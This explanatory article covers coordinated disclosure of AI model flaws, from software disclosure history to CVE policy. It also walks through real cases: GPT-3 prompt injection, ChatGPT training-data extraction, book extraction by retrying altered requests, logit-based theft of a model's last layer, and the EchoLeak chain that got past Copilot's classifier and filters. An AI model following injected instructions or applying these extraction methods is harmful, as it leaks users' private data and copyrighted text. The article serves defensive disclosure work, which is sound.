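# Coordinated Disclosure of Vulnerabilities in AI Models

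## What does it mean to disclose a vulnerability in an AI model?

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is the practice of reporting a vulnerability first to those who can fix it, and to the public after a fix exists or an agreed time has passed. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone can exploit to break a security or safety property of a system. Software companies and independent researchers developed the practice for bugs in ordinary programs. People outside an AI developer who find weaknesses in its models now face the same questions about whom to tell and when.

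Suppose a university researcher finds a way of phrasing requests that makes a popular chatbot answer almost anything, including questions about weapons that it normally refuses. This is a universal jailbreak, a single technique that bypasses a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. The researcher has to decide whom to tell, how much to share, and when to publish. The developer is the obvious choice, but hospitals and banks may have built products on the same model, and the technique may work on rival models too. A full transcript would let the developer, and anyone else who sees it, reproduce the problem. Publishing everything immediately would warn users but also help attackers, while waiting for a fix would leave users unaware of the problem for as long as the developer takes.

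### How software settled the question

In the early years of networked computing, people who found a bug usually told the vendor quietly and hoped for a repair, as the security writer Schneier (2001) recounted in *Full Disclosure*. In November 1988, the Morris worm, a self-replicating program, spread through research and defense computers on the early internet. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) responded by creating a Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University. The team began on November 14, according to *Communications of the ACM*. When DARPA (1988) announced the team that December, it argued that no single organization could keep enough expertise in-house to handle threats across so many kinds of machine. The team's coordination center, CERT/CC, became a coordinator, a third party that passes reports between finders and affected developers.

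CERT/CC checked each report, alerted the vendors and published the details once a fix was available. Schneier objected to waiting for a fix, because a vendor that never produced one never faced publication. Vendors had no reason to hurry, and many vulnerabilities stayed open for years. Some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to go public. Many researchers grew frustrated and turned to full disclosure, the immediate publication of everything. Their main venue was Bugtraq, a mailing list that started in 1993 as an open forum with no limits on technical detail, according to the computing professionals' association USENIX (1999).

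The quarrel peaked in 2001, after a year of destructive worms. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001), who managed Microsoft's security response center, partly blamed researchers for the worms. He pointed out that all five worms he listed used vulnerabilities for which someone had published step-by-step instructions. Some even contained the same file names and code as the instructions. He also rejected the idea that publication pushes users to protect themselves, since patches had been available for up to a year and few people had installed them.

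Schneier replied with a graph he called the window of exposure, which plots the danger from a vulnerability against time. The danger rises as more people learn of the vulnerability, jumps when someone writes a tool that automates the attack, and falls after a patch comes out, though never to zero, because many machines go unpatched. The aim is to make the area under the curve as small as possible. Secrecy is meant to keep the danger low while it lasts, and publication is meant to end it sooner. Schneier thought publication worked better, because attackers often know of a bug long before the vendor does and vendors tended to dismiss any report without working code as theoretical.

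Culp's evidence strongly supports a narrower claim than the one he wanted to make. The worms struck machines whose owners could already have patched them, so they are evidence against distributing ready-made attack code, and Schneier agreed that distributing easy-to-use exploits was irresponsible. Both men also wanted researchers to tell the vendor first, but Culp wanted them to withhold the details until the patch was complete, while Schneier wanted them to set a publication date a few weeks away and keep to it.

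CERT/CC had already adopted a deadline by then. *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000), posted to Bugtraq, announced that from October 9, 2000, the center would publish every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed, though it could make exceptions and publish earlier or later. CERT/CC still uses the 45-day deadline and defends it against both camps in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, arguing that large organizations already find 45 days hard to meet, and that if nobody responsible publishes at all, finders feel that they have to go public themselves to make the vendor act.

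The better-known figure of 90 days owes much to Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software. Its researchers had spent over a decade letting vendors choose the disclosure date, and Project Zero (2019) reported that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. So the team set a fixed disclosure window (the period between private notice and publication, also called an embargo). By July 2025 it had recorded 2,131 vulnerabilities under the 90-day deadline and published 95 of them without a patch, so vendors fixed 95.5% in time. These are the team's own figures, and the only comparison is with its earlier experience, but the contrast is large. The team has rarely made exceptions. The longest was 216 days, for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

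The 90-day disclosure window has always rested on a judgment about how long a bug will stay secret, and that judgment is changing. In *Policy and Disclosure*, published on November 13, 2026, Silvanovich (2026) announced that Project Zero will shorten its window to 60 days on February 2, 2027 and to 30 days on January 3, 2028. Language models have made it more likely that an attacker will find the same bug during the embargo, and they let attackers work out a bug from its patch almost immediately. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) followed three days later. For much the same reasons, it cuts the company's window from 90 days to 30 for the most serious bugs and 45 for the rest, starting with bugs it reports to software makers from January 1, 2027. The two policies differ on whether to wait after a patch is released before publishing details.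 Project Zero dropped its 30-day pause because, Silvanovich argues, it gives a false sense of secrecy, while Anthropic only shortened its pause from 45 days to 30.

### The steps from discovery to publication

CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* reduces coordinated vulnerability disclosure to two questions that everyone involved keeps asking: what should I do about this, and who else needs to know what, and when? The process ends when nobody involved has anything left to do or anyone else to tell.

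Disclosure begins when someone discovers a weakness. The finder confirms that it is real, ideally doing no more testing than that requires, and writes a report. The report should contain a summary, a proof of concept (the smallest demonstration that triggers the problem) and some assessment of the impact, according to *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote with the National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts. The agencies want vendors to answer within a set time, such as two to three business days, and to keep these reports out of ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook them or leak them by accident. If the vendor does not answer at all, the finder can turn to a coordinator.

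Next, the vendor's staff validate the report by trying to reproduce the problem. Some reports fail at this stage because they omit a necessary detail or describe something the vendor already knows about. The vendor then triages the rest, ranking them against everything else waiting for an engineer. The fix that follows is often a patch, but a change of settings can also work. CISA advises vendors to send the fix to the finder for checking and to look for other bugs of the same class.

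The vendor then issues an advisory, a public notice that describes the vulnerability, says how severe it is and tells customers what to do. The advisory usually comes with a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier and a CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) score. A CVE identifier is a catalog number for a single publicly disclosed vulnerability, and professionals use it to make sure they are discussing the same one, according to the CVE Program's *About CVE*. A CVSS score rates severity from 0 to 10. Under the current versions of CVSS, the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) labels scores of 9.0 or higher critical.

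The technical details can be published the same day or weeks later, often by the finder. Even then, with most software, each deployer (the organization that runs the product or builds on it) still has to install the fix.

CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely as more parties learn of a vulnerability before publication and as they have to keep it secret for longer. This is one reason why telling everyone who might be affected can backfire.

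### Where in an AI system a flaw can sit

A report is only useful to whoever controls the faulty part, and an AI product has several parts under different hands.

The lowest layer is the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns input into output. Refusal training is a later stage of the same process, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. The resulting tendency to refuse is spread through the weights along with everything else the model has learned, so an engineer cannot fix a failure by correcting a single faulty line of code.

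Classifiers are separate, smaller models that screen requests or answers and block some of them. A developer can retrain or replace one without changing the main model. The programming interface, or API, is the channel through which outside software sends requests and receives answers. At this layer, the developer checks accounts, limits the number of requests and decides whether to return only plain text or numerical scores as well. The outermost layer is the application, which consists of the standing instructions a deployer writes for the model, the documents the model reads, and the tools it can operate, such as email or a web browser.

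The developer of a hosted model, which runs on servers that the developer or a cloud partner controls, can normally change everything up to the API, and the deployer is responsible for the application. If the model's weights are open, anyone who has downloaded them has a copy that the developer cannot change.

Many reports about AI products concern ordinary code. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) lists CVE records for NumPy, TensorFlow and PyTorch, programming libraries that many people use to build models, and another for a case in which an attacker could run code on a machine through a language model. The process for disclosing software vulnerabilities was built for reports like these and is less suited to weaknesses in what a model has learned. When the firm Skylight Cyber found such a weakness in a malware detector made by Cylance, CERT/CC published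 a note about it, but the finding never received a CVE identifier.

### The main kinds of flaw, and whom they harm

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that bypasses its safeguards. The attacker is the user, so the victims are mostly third parties, such as the target of a scam or the people a weapon would injure. They have no account with the developer and cannot install an update to protect themselves.

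A prompt injection puts the user at risk. An attacker places hostile instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an incoming email, and the model follows them against the user's interest. For example, an assistant with access to someone's mailbox might forward private messages to a stranger. The deployer is also harmed, since the breach happens inside its product. The deployer may be able to limit the damage by removing the model's access to tools.

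Training-data extraction means making a model reproduce text it was trained on. This harms people whose private details were in that text, and it can harm whoever owns the writing. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. As evidence that OpenAI had trained on its work without permission, the newspaper offered articles that ChatGPT had repeated word for word.

Model extraction is the copying of a model, or part of one, by someone who can only send it queries. It harms the developer, who paid for the original, and a good enough copy also lets attackers practice in private. An early case involved the security company Proofpoint. An outsider with enough examples and the scores that Proofpoint's system had assigned to them could train an imitation and use it to look for ways past the real system. Cattell and colleagues identify this as the first CVE for an issue caused by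 a machine learning model. The remedy was to change the interface so that it gave out less information with each answer.

Jailbreaks do not fit easily into the software definition of a vulnerability. The CVE program counts something as a vulnerability if exploiting it harms confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning that secrets get out, someone tampers with data or behavior, or the service goes down. Extracting training data clearly harms confidentiality. A jailbreak may harm none of the three in the usual sense, because the attacker has not broken into anything and the service works as before, except that it has written something its developer meant it to refuse.

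Many people therefore use a wider term, flaw, for any condition or behavior that lets a system violate a stated or implied policy, with or without an attacker. A hiring model that marks down applicants from one ethnic group has a flaw, though nobody is attacking it. Cattell and colleagues define the word slightly differently, as unexpected behavior outside the intent and scope set down by the model's makers, so what counts as a flaw depends a good deal on how carefully the makers wrote them. They want a separate disclosure process for such flaws, but people disagree about whether AI needs one.

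There is less dispute that reporting currently works poorly. Longpre and Appel write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers who find flaws in AI systems tell nobody, or tell only one developer when other developers' models share the flaw. They blame weak legal protection and the lack of a body to pass reports on. They do not say how many reports went missing, and that number is probably impossible to determine.

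### Flaws in models and flaws that models find

Disclosing vulnerabilities that AI systems find in other people's software is a separate subject with its own policies. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) applies to bugs that the company's staff and tools find in open-source and commercial programs. OpenAI keeps these reports private by default, usually publishes only with the vendor's consent and does not commit to a strict timeline. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers vulnerabilities found by its Claude models and includes the new 30- and 45-day targets.

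Both policies cover cases where the AI company finds a vulnerability and someone else must fix it. With a jailbreak, the company is the vendor and might itself prefer a longer embargo. Its outbound deadlines don't bind it in that case. The researcher with the Monday jailbreak would need the company's inbound rules, which Anthropic, for example, keeps in a separate document, its Responsible Disclosure Policy.

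## Which software disclosure rules carry over to AI models, and which break?

The first steps of software disclosure, a private report and a prompt reply, need little change for AI. OpenAI (2025), in its CVE assignment policy, aims to acknowledge reports of technical vulnerabilities within three business days and asks finders to keep them confidential while it works on a fix. Both rules would also work for a jailbreak. The difficulties start when staff try to validate a report about something the model has learned. They have to decide whether the model did anything wrong, reproduce the behavior, determine who should fix it and check that the fix worked.

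### Deciding whether the model did anything wrong

A program that shows one customer another customer's files has clearly failed. It is harder to tell when a language model has failed, because nobody has written down the right answer to every request. Models also routinely make mistakes. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter, which everyone expects to miss some emails. A report of one missed email, or even of thousands, may only call for more training data. A report that describes an easy way to get past the filter is far more valuable. Some outputs, however, are so bad that a developer will not accept even one.

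The vendor usually decides where a report falls in this range. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found seven that excluded some reports because the model was behaving as expected. The travel company Skyscanner, for instance, described some issues as "acceptable behavior from LLM models". Skyscanner may well be right about many of them, but a finder who disagrees can do little except go public.

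The severity of a flaw also depends on where the model is used. *Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2024) points out that an attack that makes a vision system confuse red and green is much more dangerous in a self-driving car than at a supermarket checkout that sorts apples. Developers of general-purpose models do not know every product that relies on their models, so they often cannot tell from the output alone how much a report matters.

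### Reproducing a failure that happens only sometimes

Chatbots usually generate text partly at random, so a prompt can succeed once and then fail several times. Piao and colleagues found five vendors that exclude irreproducible problems, including Meta, which rules out those that "cannot consistently be reproduced". This is a bad rule for jailbreaks. If an attack has an independent 1% chance of working on each attempt, an engineer who tries it ten times has about a 90% chance of seeing it fail every time. An attacker who runs it 300 times with a script has about a 95% chance of at least one success, which is enough for some purposes.

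There is no obvious success rate at which a failure starts to count. Cattell and colleagues want reports to be statistically valid, but they set no general threshold and leave the judgment to each case. That seems right, since the threshold depends on how much harm a single success would do and how many attempts the developer would allow before stepping in. A finder can at least report the number of attempts and successes, which is more useful than a single striking transcript.

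The model may also change before anyone checks the report. Developers update hosted models frequently, and users often cannot see which version they are using. Bieringer and colleagues want reports to include an exact version number, which developers would have to show to users. They also note that outsiders cannot easily verify a report about a confidential model, and they suggest demonstrating the underlying mechanism on a public one. For example, if a certain string makes a private model repeat its training data, other developers could learn from seeing the same thing happen on an open model. This only works if the finder has identified the real cause, which Bieringer and colleagues concede may be very hard or even impossible.

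*Securing AI*, a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends that people who disclose machine-learning vulnerabilities try harder to supply exploits. One reason is that existing exploits tended to ignore practical obstacles, such as getting access to the system or coping with changes in lighting. This is good advice for attacks on image recognition, but including a working jailbreak is riskier because it can be text that any reader of the report can paste into a chatbot.

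### Finding who is responsible

Software disclosure already has ways of handling a component that many products share, and an AI model can be such a component, just as a software library can. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* (July 2026) describes how a flaw in one model could spread quietly to dozens of products and services. The university's Software Engineering Institute, home of CERT/CC, helped develop an open-source platform for reporting such flaws and coordinating the response. By summer 2023, the institute's researchers had seen an urgent need for a separate AI response team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*.

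Tracing the cause of a weakness is harder in an AI model than in a software library. Engineers can often trace a software bug to a specific part of a program. A model's weakness may come from polluted training data, reused weights or code that altered the model during training, and Bieringer and colleagues argue that it may be impossible to prove which one was responsible. Many attacks also work on whole families of models, so every developer's model may have a weakness that no developer introduced.

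Before chatbots were widely used, CERT/CC staff used a thought experiment to consider giving machine learning flaws identifiers, as is done for software vulnerabilities (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2021, *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*). They considered both algorithms and individual trained models. An identifier for an algorithm would cover every model that uses it, but there would be no single owner to make repairs. An identifier for a trained model would point to an owner, but the same weakness might then need hundreds of entries.

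### Confirming that a fix worked

When a software vendor releases a new version, the finder checks that the proof of concept no longer works. A model can pass the same check and still be vulnerable to a reworded prompt. Bieringer and colleagues write that attackers often have dozens, and sometimes hundreds, of ways to maliciously change an input. Even if one exact prompt fails 300 times in a row, that only shows, with about 95% confidence, that its success rate is below 1%.

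Some vendors turn reports away because they lack a complete fix. In policies quoted by Piao and colleagues, Google writes that fully mitigating jailbreaks may be "completely infeasible", and OpenAI excludes model security issues from its bounty because they are not standalone vulnerabilities that it can fix directly. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say that companies can usually implement a fix once they learn about a jailbreak. These claims are compatible, because Google is referring to jailbreaks in general and Barton-Cooper and Gleave to particular ones. A developer that cannot prevent every jailbreak therefore still has good reason to accept reports of individual ones.

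A disclosure window is also harder to choose for AI models, because there may be no complete fix to wait for. Bieringer and colleagues instead propose "disclosure datasets," in which organizations would collect harmful prompts and other attack data and share them in batches. Developers would use each batch to harden their next systems. This would take fewer resources than handling every case separately, but a report of a serious attack might have to wait for the next batch, so urgent cases would need a faster route. A fixed deadline like CERT/CC's 45 days is easier to carry over, because it doesn't depend on the vendor having a fix.

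### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

Cattell and colleagues try to supply the missing specification with a proposal called Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. Under it, a developer publishes an extended version of the model card, the standard document describing a model. The card must state the system's intent and scope, and reports are judged against it.

The card's intent section contains a mission statement and, where possible, measurable targets, such as a false positive rate of 0.001 and a false negative rate of 0.1 for a malware detector. The scope section lists known problems that the developer cannot or will not fix within the next year. Someone who releases a language model with no protections could list prompt injection there. The card also covers the system as a whole. If a language model can produce hate speech but its developer promises that a classifier will block it, any hate speech that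 gets through is a flaw in the system.

A finder submits inputs and outputs and argues that they contradict the model card. The vendor checks whether the samples support the claim, and then whether the behavior falls outside the stated intent and within scope. The vendor can also reject a report on statistical grounds, which matters for claims of bias because anyone can pick twenty unfair answers from a model that treats groups equally on average.

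Cattell and colleagues propose letting a finder whose report is rejected appeal to a panel of independent adjudicators. The vendor could show the panel confidential data, and the panel could still rule in the finder's favor. Software has similar procedures, including appeals within the CVE program and mediation on bug bounty platforms. But the CVE program lets many companies assign identifiers for flaws in their own products, and Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that taking sole authority away from the vendor would be a significant change.

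Once the vendor or the panel accepts a report, the system keeps the samples and periodically reruns them, because a flaw that disappears in one version can return in a later one. A developer could adopt this step without the rest of the proposal.

The main weakness is that developers write their own cards, so if a company promises little, few problems will count as flaws. Cattell and colleagues contrast Meta's extensive card for its Llama 2 model with the card for a model from the French company Mistral, which they call too sparse for the process. They try to limit this problem with a "common use" clause, which brings a purpose into scope when enough people use the model for it, even if the developer never planned for it. They don't specify how many people are enough.

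They organized a trial of the process for DEF CON 32, a 2024 hacker conference. Participants were to receive model cards and prepare statistically valid reports, vendors would respond, and independent experts would settle disputes. A conference exercise can test whether these steps work together, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a company would accept an embarrassing ruling on one of its main products.

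### Which AI flaws get a CVE identifier

The CVE program has kept closer to its existing definition of a vulnerability. According to the CVE Board (2025) minutes for October 1, its AI working group had drafted a playbook on when vulnerabilities in AI systems should receive identifiers. The draft focused on prompt injection and bugs in how software loads saved model files. The group emphasized that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves.

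NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* goes further and proposes two tests for giving a model its own identifier. The model must have failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and the problem must be specific enough to that model that an identifier would help users find and repair it. NVIDIA thinks models almost never meet these tests, because a jailbroken model is still turning inputs into outputs as it was trained to do. It compares the model to a database that answers a malicious query because an application failed to filter it. The one exception it allows is a model with a backdoor, a hidden behavior that someone planted by poisoning the training data, because that defect belongs to a specific set of weights.

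The comparison to software vulnerability databases works well for an application that gives a model too much access, but less well for jailbreaks. Some attacks succeed on one version of a model and fail on the next, which would be useful for a deployer choosing between the two to know. A vulnerability identifier could be used to record which versions an attack affects, even if the deployer had no patch to install.

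A company can also become a CVE Numbering Authority, which the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* define as an organization with authority to assign identifiers and publish records. OpenAI is one, but its policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and other safety problems, and directs finders to separate channels for them. OpenAI also generally reserves identifiers for software it distributes, so problems on its own servers usually do not get one. A ChatGPT jailbreak is therefore excluded as a safety problem, and would probably not get an identifier anyway because ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers.

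Prompt injection has a firmer place in the system because it has its own class in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalog of the types of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page links 32 vulnerability records to that class, but the true number of cases is probably higher, since whoever writes a record can choose a different class. In July, the CVE Program (2026) held a forum on AI that focused on a different problem, the growing volume of software bugs that AI finds.

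### British advice on safeguard bypasses

Two British agencies, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the AI Security Institute (AISI), looked for a middle course in AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, which they published in September 2025. The post covers safeguard bypass disclosure programs and safeguard bypass bounty programs; the latter offer rewards. As quoted in Intigriti's *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*, it lists jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection together as ways to bypass safeguards. The CVE program separates the two because it considers what an attack breaks.

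Under the agencies' principles, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, a program should have a clearly defined scope so that participants know what counts as success. The developer should review its own safeguards and deal with the weaknesses it finds before inviting outsiders. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example through unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing them. A shareable record of the exact conversation removes one common cause of failed reproductions, but not randomness in the model's answers.

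The agencies also warned that triage can be expensive and that having a program does not automatically make a model safer. Rowe reports in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that developers need mature security management and disclosure handling first, because otherwise they may mishandle the bypasses people send them. A company that opens a bounty without enough staff to read the submissions could accumulate working attacks without fixing the flaws they exploit.

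The agencies' open questions still include several of the problems that make AI flaws hard to handle: how to judge severity without knowing where a model is used, how to mitigate the weaknesses people find, and how developers could work together on attacks that transfer between models.

### One prompt injection and one jailbreak

People disagree about whether AI flaws differ fundamentally from other software flaws. In what Piao and colleagues call an outcome-oriented perspective, whether an attack violates a security property matters more than how it works. A command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model. Much of what seems new may be that people expect AI companies to do more to prevent harm than other software makers. For example, nobody expects a spell-checker to refuse to correct an abusive letter. Bieringer and colleagues, however,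 call the attempt to apply existing methods "doomed to fail", mainly because of the problems with causes, confidential models and incomplete fixes.

The outcome-oriented view works well for a prompt injection in GitLab, a platform where teams store code and track tasks, called issues. An attacker could use the injection to steal the contents of a private issue, according to the CVE record in GCVE's *CWE 1427*. A researcher reported it through GitLab's bug bounty program. It affected versions from 16.0 onward, and GitLab fixed it in 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. The attack clearly broke confidentiality, one vendor was responsible for the product, and customers knew which version to install. Nobody had to settle what the model was meant to do, because an outsider should not be able to read a private issue whatever the model's purpose. New rules would have added little for GitLab's customers, but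 they might have helped other companies that had connected the same model to their own private records, since a list of GitLab versions is no use to them.

A universal jailbreak that got a hosted chatbot to answer questions about weapons on 5% of attempts would not compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability, so the software definition of a vulnerability would not cover it. Google's policy rejects jailbreaks partly because they only affect "a user's own session". That reason is sensible when the output is merely rude, but answers about weapons could help the user injure other people.

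If the list of bad outcomes included harm to third parties, the developer's staff could see why the weapons jailbreak matters and dismiss one that produces only rude poems. They would still lack a good procedure for handling the weapons jailbreak. An engineer who tried the prompt ten times would more likely than not see it fail every time. There would be no fixed version for customers to install, and blocking the reported wording would show little about whether other wordings still work. The case for new rules is much stronger here. The developer's published policy can serve as the specification, the finder can report a measured success rate, and the developer can repeat the test after every update. Even so, "doomed to fail" is too strong, because private notice and a prompt reply are as useful for this jailbreak as they were for the GitLab bug.

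## What happened to flaws that researchers reported since 2022?

GitLab could fix its prompt injection flaw within one product, but the earliest known report of prompt injection concerned a language model itself, which was much harder to fix. On May 3, 2022, the AI security company Preamble found that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, would abandon a classification task and follow instructions placed in the text it was classifying. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) reports that the company emailed OpenAI that day, that OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes, and that Preamble sent more examples on May 4 and ideas for reducing the risk on May 19.

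Preamble kept its report private until September 22. By then the attack was already in the news because other people had found it and discussed it openly. Preamble had called it "command injection". The programmer Simon Willison coined the name now in use, "prompt injection", that September, according to Wikipedia's *Prompt injection*.

The embargo allowed time for a fix, but none ever came. A language model receives its instructions and the text it is working on as one stream, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. Preamble recalls in *5 Years of Defending AI and the Vulnerability Class That Reshaped the Industry* that it proposed a more fundamental change, which would label each token (a word or piece of a word) as trusted or untrusted, so that commands could come only from trusted ones. It also recalls that the attack posed little threat to customers in 2022, when most models had no connection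 to outside systems. The silence therefore probably did little direct harm, but companies that started building on GPT-3 that summer could have used the warning, and OpenAI gained little from the silence.

Prompt injection remained a problem after the model in which researchers had reported it was retired. In November 2025, Tenable's *HackedGPT* described seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques in ChatGPT, including new prompt injections that could expose a user's private information.

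### Text that models had memorized

On July 11, 2023, the researcher Milad Nasr was working on attacks for an unrelated paper when ChatGPT responded very strangely to a prompt that repeated a word. His team did not understand what it had found until July 31, when it found long passages in ChatGPT's output that matched a public collection of training text. The team sent OpenAI a draft paper on August 30 and published on November 28, 90 days later, according to its post *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*.

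ChatGPT at first seemed unusually safe because standard extraction methods got almost no training data out of it, probably because its later training as a chat assistant had taught it to answer in a different style. When asked to repeat one word endlessly, it eventually dropped that style and produced ordinary internet text, some of it copied from its training data. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) report in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that ChatGPT copied training data about 150 times as often this way as when it was behaving normally. They recovered more than 10,000 examples for $200 in query fees and estimated that spending more would yield over ten times as many. The output often included real email addresses and phone numbers.

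These figures are reliable for what they measure. The team looked for runs of 50 tokens that matched a nine-terabyte collection of web text word for word. It had found that, apart from quotations, unrelated news articles shared no run longer than 25 tokens. The count is probably too low, since ChatGPT may have memorized text missing from the collection.

The disclosure window protected less than it seemed to, because the technique was already circulating. Nasr and colleagues note that several other people found it in early August, before OpenAI had received the report, but did not realize that the strange text was training data. The embargo kept only the technique's significance secret, and an attacker could have worked that out by searching the web for a few sentences from the output.

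The attack had stopped working by the time SecurityWeek covered the paper. The researchers thought the patch dealt only with their particular prompt. They explain in their post that a developer can train a model to refuse requests for endless repetition, or filter them out, without changing how much text the model has memorized or how readily it slips out of its chat style.

Later models had the same underlying problem. In August 2025, researchers at Stanford and Yale found that they could extract long stretches of copyrighted books from four commercial models (Ahmed, Cooper et al., 2026, *Extracting books from production language models*). They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking for more. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 complied without a jailbreak. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers sent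 randomly altered versions of the request until one worked.

For the first Harry Potter book, this took 258 attempts with Claude and 5,179 with GPT-4.1. Claude then reproduced 95.8% of the book nearly word for word, while GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter, at 4.0%. Gemini reached 76.8% and Grok 70.3%. Each figure comes from a single run, and settings differed between models, so the figures are not a ranking. Most of the team's experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. Even so, Claude's safeguard gives rights holders little protection if 258 automated attempts can bypass it.

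The researchers notified all four developers on September 9, 2025, and gave them 90 days. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. On November 29, the team noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Claude's own interface, but companies routinely retire old models and no evidence links this withdrawal to the report. When the 90 days ended on December 9, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. The paper came out in January 2026 and included full comparisons with the original text for only two books, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, both out of copyright.

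Reports of this kind also carry legal risk for the developer. Ahmed and colleagues point out that judges in two US copyright cases had found no compelling evidence that the models could reproduce the plaintiffs' works. A developer that publicly confirmed such a report would supply some of that evidence. This gives developers a reason to say little about what they have fixed, whether or not it influenced any of these four.

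### An interface that gave away part of a model

Google and OpenAI had a better repair available for a flaw in their programming interfaces, because it depended on a particular combination of features.

The last layer of a language model turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The list is much shorter than the vocabulary, with perhaps 2,048 numbers compared to tens of thousands of tokens. If *h* is the length of the list and **W** is the last layer's matrix, every set of scores is **W** multiplied by some list of *h* numbers. All the sets therefore lie in a space of *h* dimensions, however many an attacker collects. The attacker can count the dimensions to find *h*, the model's width, and can use the same data to recover **W**, except for a change of coordinates that can't be determined from the outputs.

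Commercial interfaces did not show customers every token's score, but some showed the scores of the likeliest tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. Customers could combine these two features to work out the remaining scores. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* to copy the last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. They estimated that copying the same layer of gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT, would cost under $2,000. They did not copy the remaining layers, and they doubted that a direct extension of the method could.

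Carlini and colleagues devised the method in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, according to their companion post, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They built a working attack in November. In December, they notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, as well as several popular services that were not, in case a variant worked on them. OpenAI gave permission before they attacked its models and confirmed the width they had found for gpt-3.5-turbo. Google changed its interface after the 90-day window, and OpenAI changed its own on March 3, 2024. The team published on March 11. They never released the width, and they deleted the data they had extracted from OpenAI's models.

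Google and OpenAI restricted the use of the two features together. Engineers could say exactly why the attack no longer worked as before, but the new limits only made it considerably more expensive, and some honest customers lost a feature. In *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users dated the change to about March 4 and traced it to the paper. Anthropic had never let customers adjust token scores, and the attack did not work on its models.

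### EchoLeak and the return of prompt injection

By 2025, companies had connected language models to mailboxes and files, which GPT-3 could not reach. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook, searches an employee's email, documents and chats to answer questions. In January 2025, after analyzing the product for about three months, the startup Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data from it by sending one email. The victim did not have to click on anything. Aim called the attack EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft that month.

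*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how several defenses failed in turn. The email addressed its instructions to a human reader, so Microsoft's classifier for prompt injections missed them. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. It followed the email's instructions and wrote an answer containing an image link with private data in the address. A filter should have removed the link but did not cover the format in which it was written. The browser then automatically fetched the image through a Microsoft Teams service that its security settings trusted, sending the data to the attacker.

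Aim's cofounder Adir Gruss said Microsoft tried to fix the Copilot flaw in April and found further problems in May (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the final fix to May. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published the full attack chain on June 11. *CVE-2025-32711* (GCVE, 2025) shows that the CVE record appeared the same day, two months after Microsoft reserved the identifier.

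Gruss thought five months was very slow for such a flaw. He blamed the delay partly on the flaw's novelty, since it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. A strict 90-day deadline would have expired in April, when Microsoft's first attempt at a fix was still incomplete. Aim chose to wait, which looks right, at least in hindsight. Because Microsoft hosted the product, a complete fix would reach every customer at once, while early publication would have given attackers a method that no customer could block.

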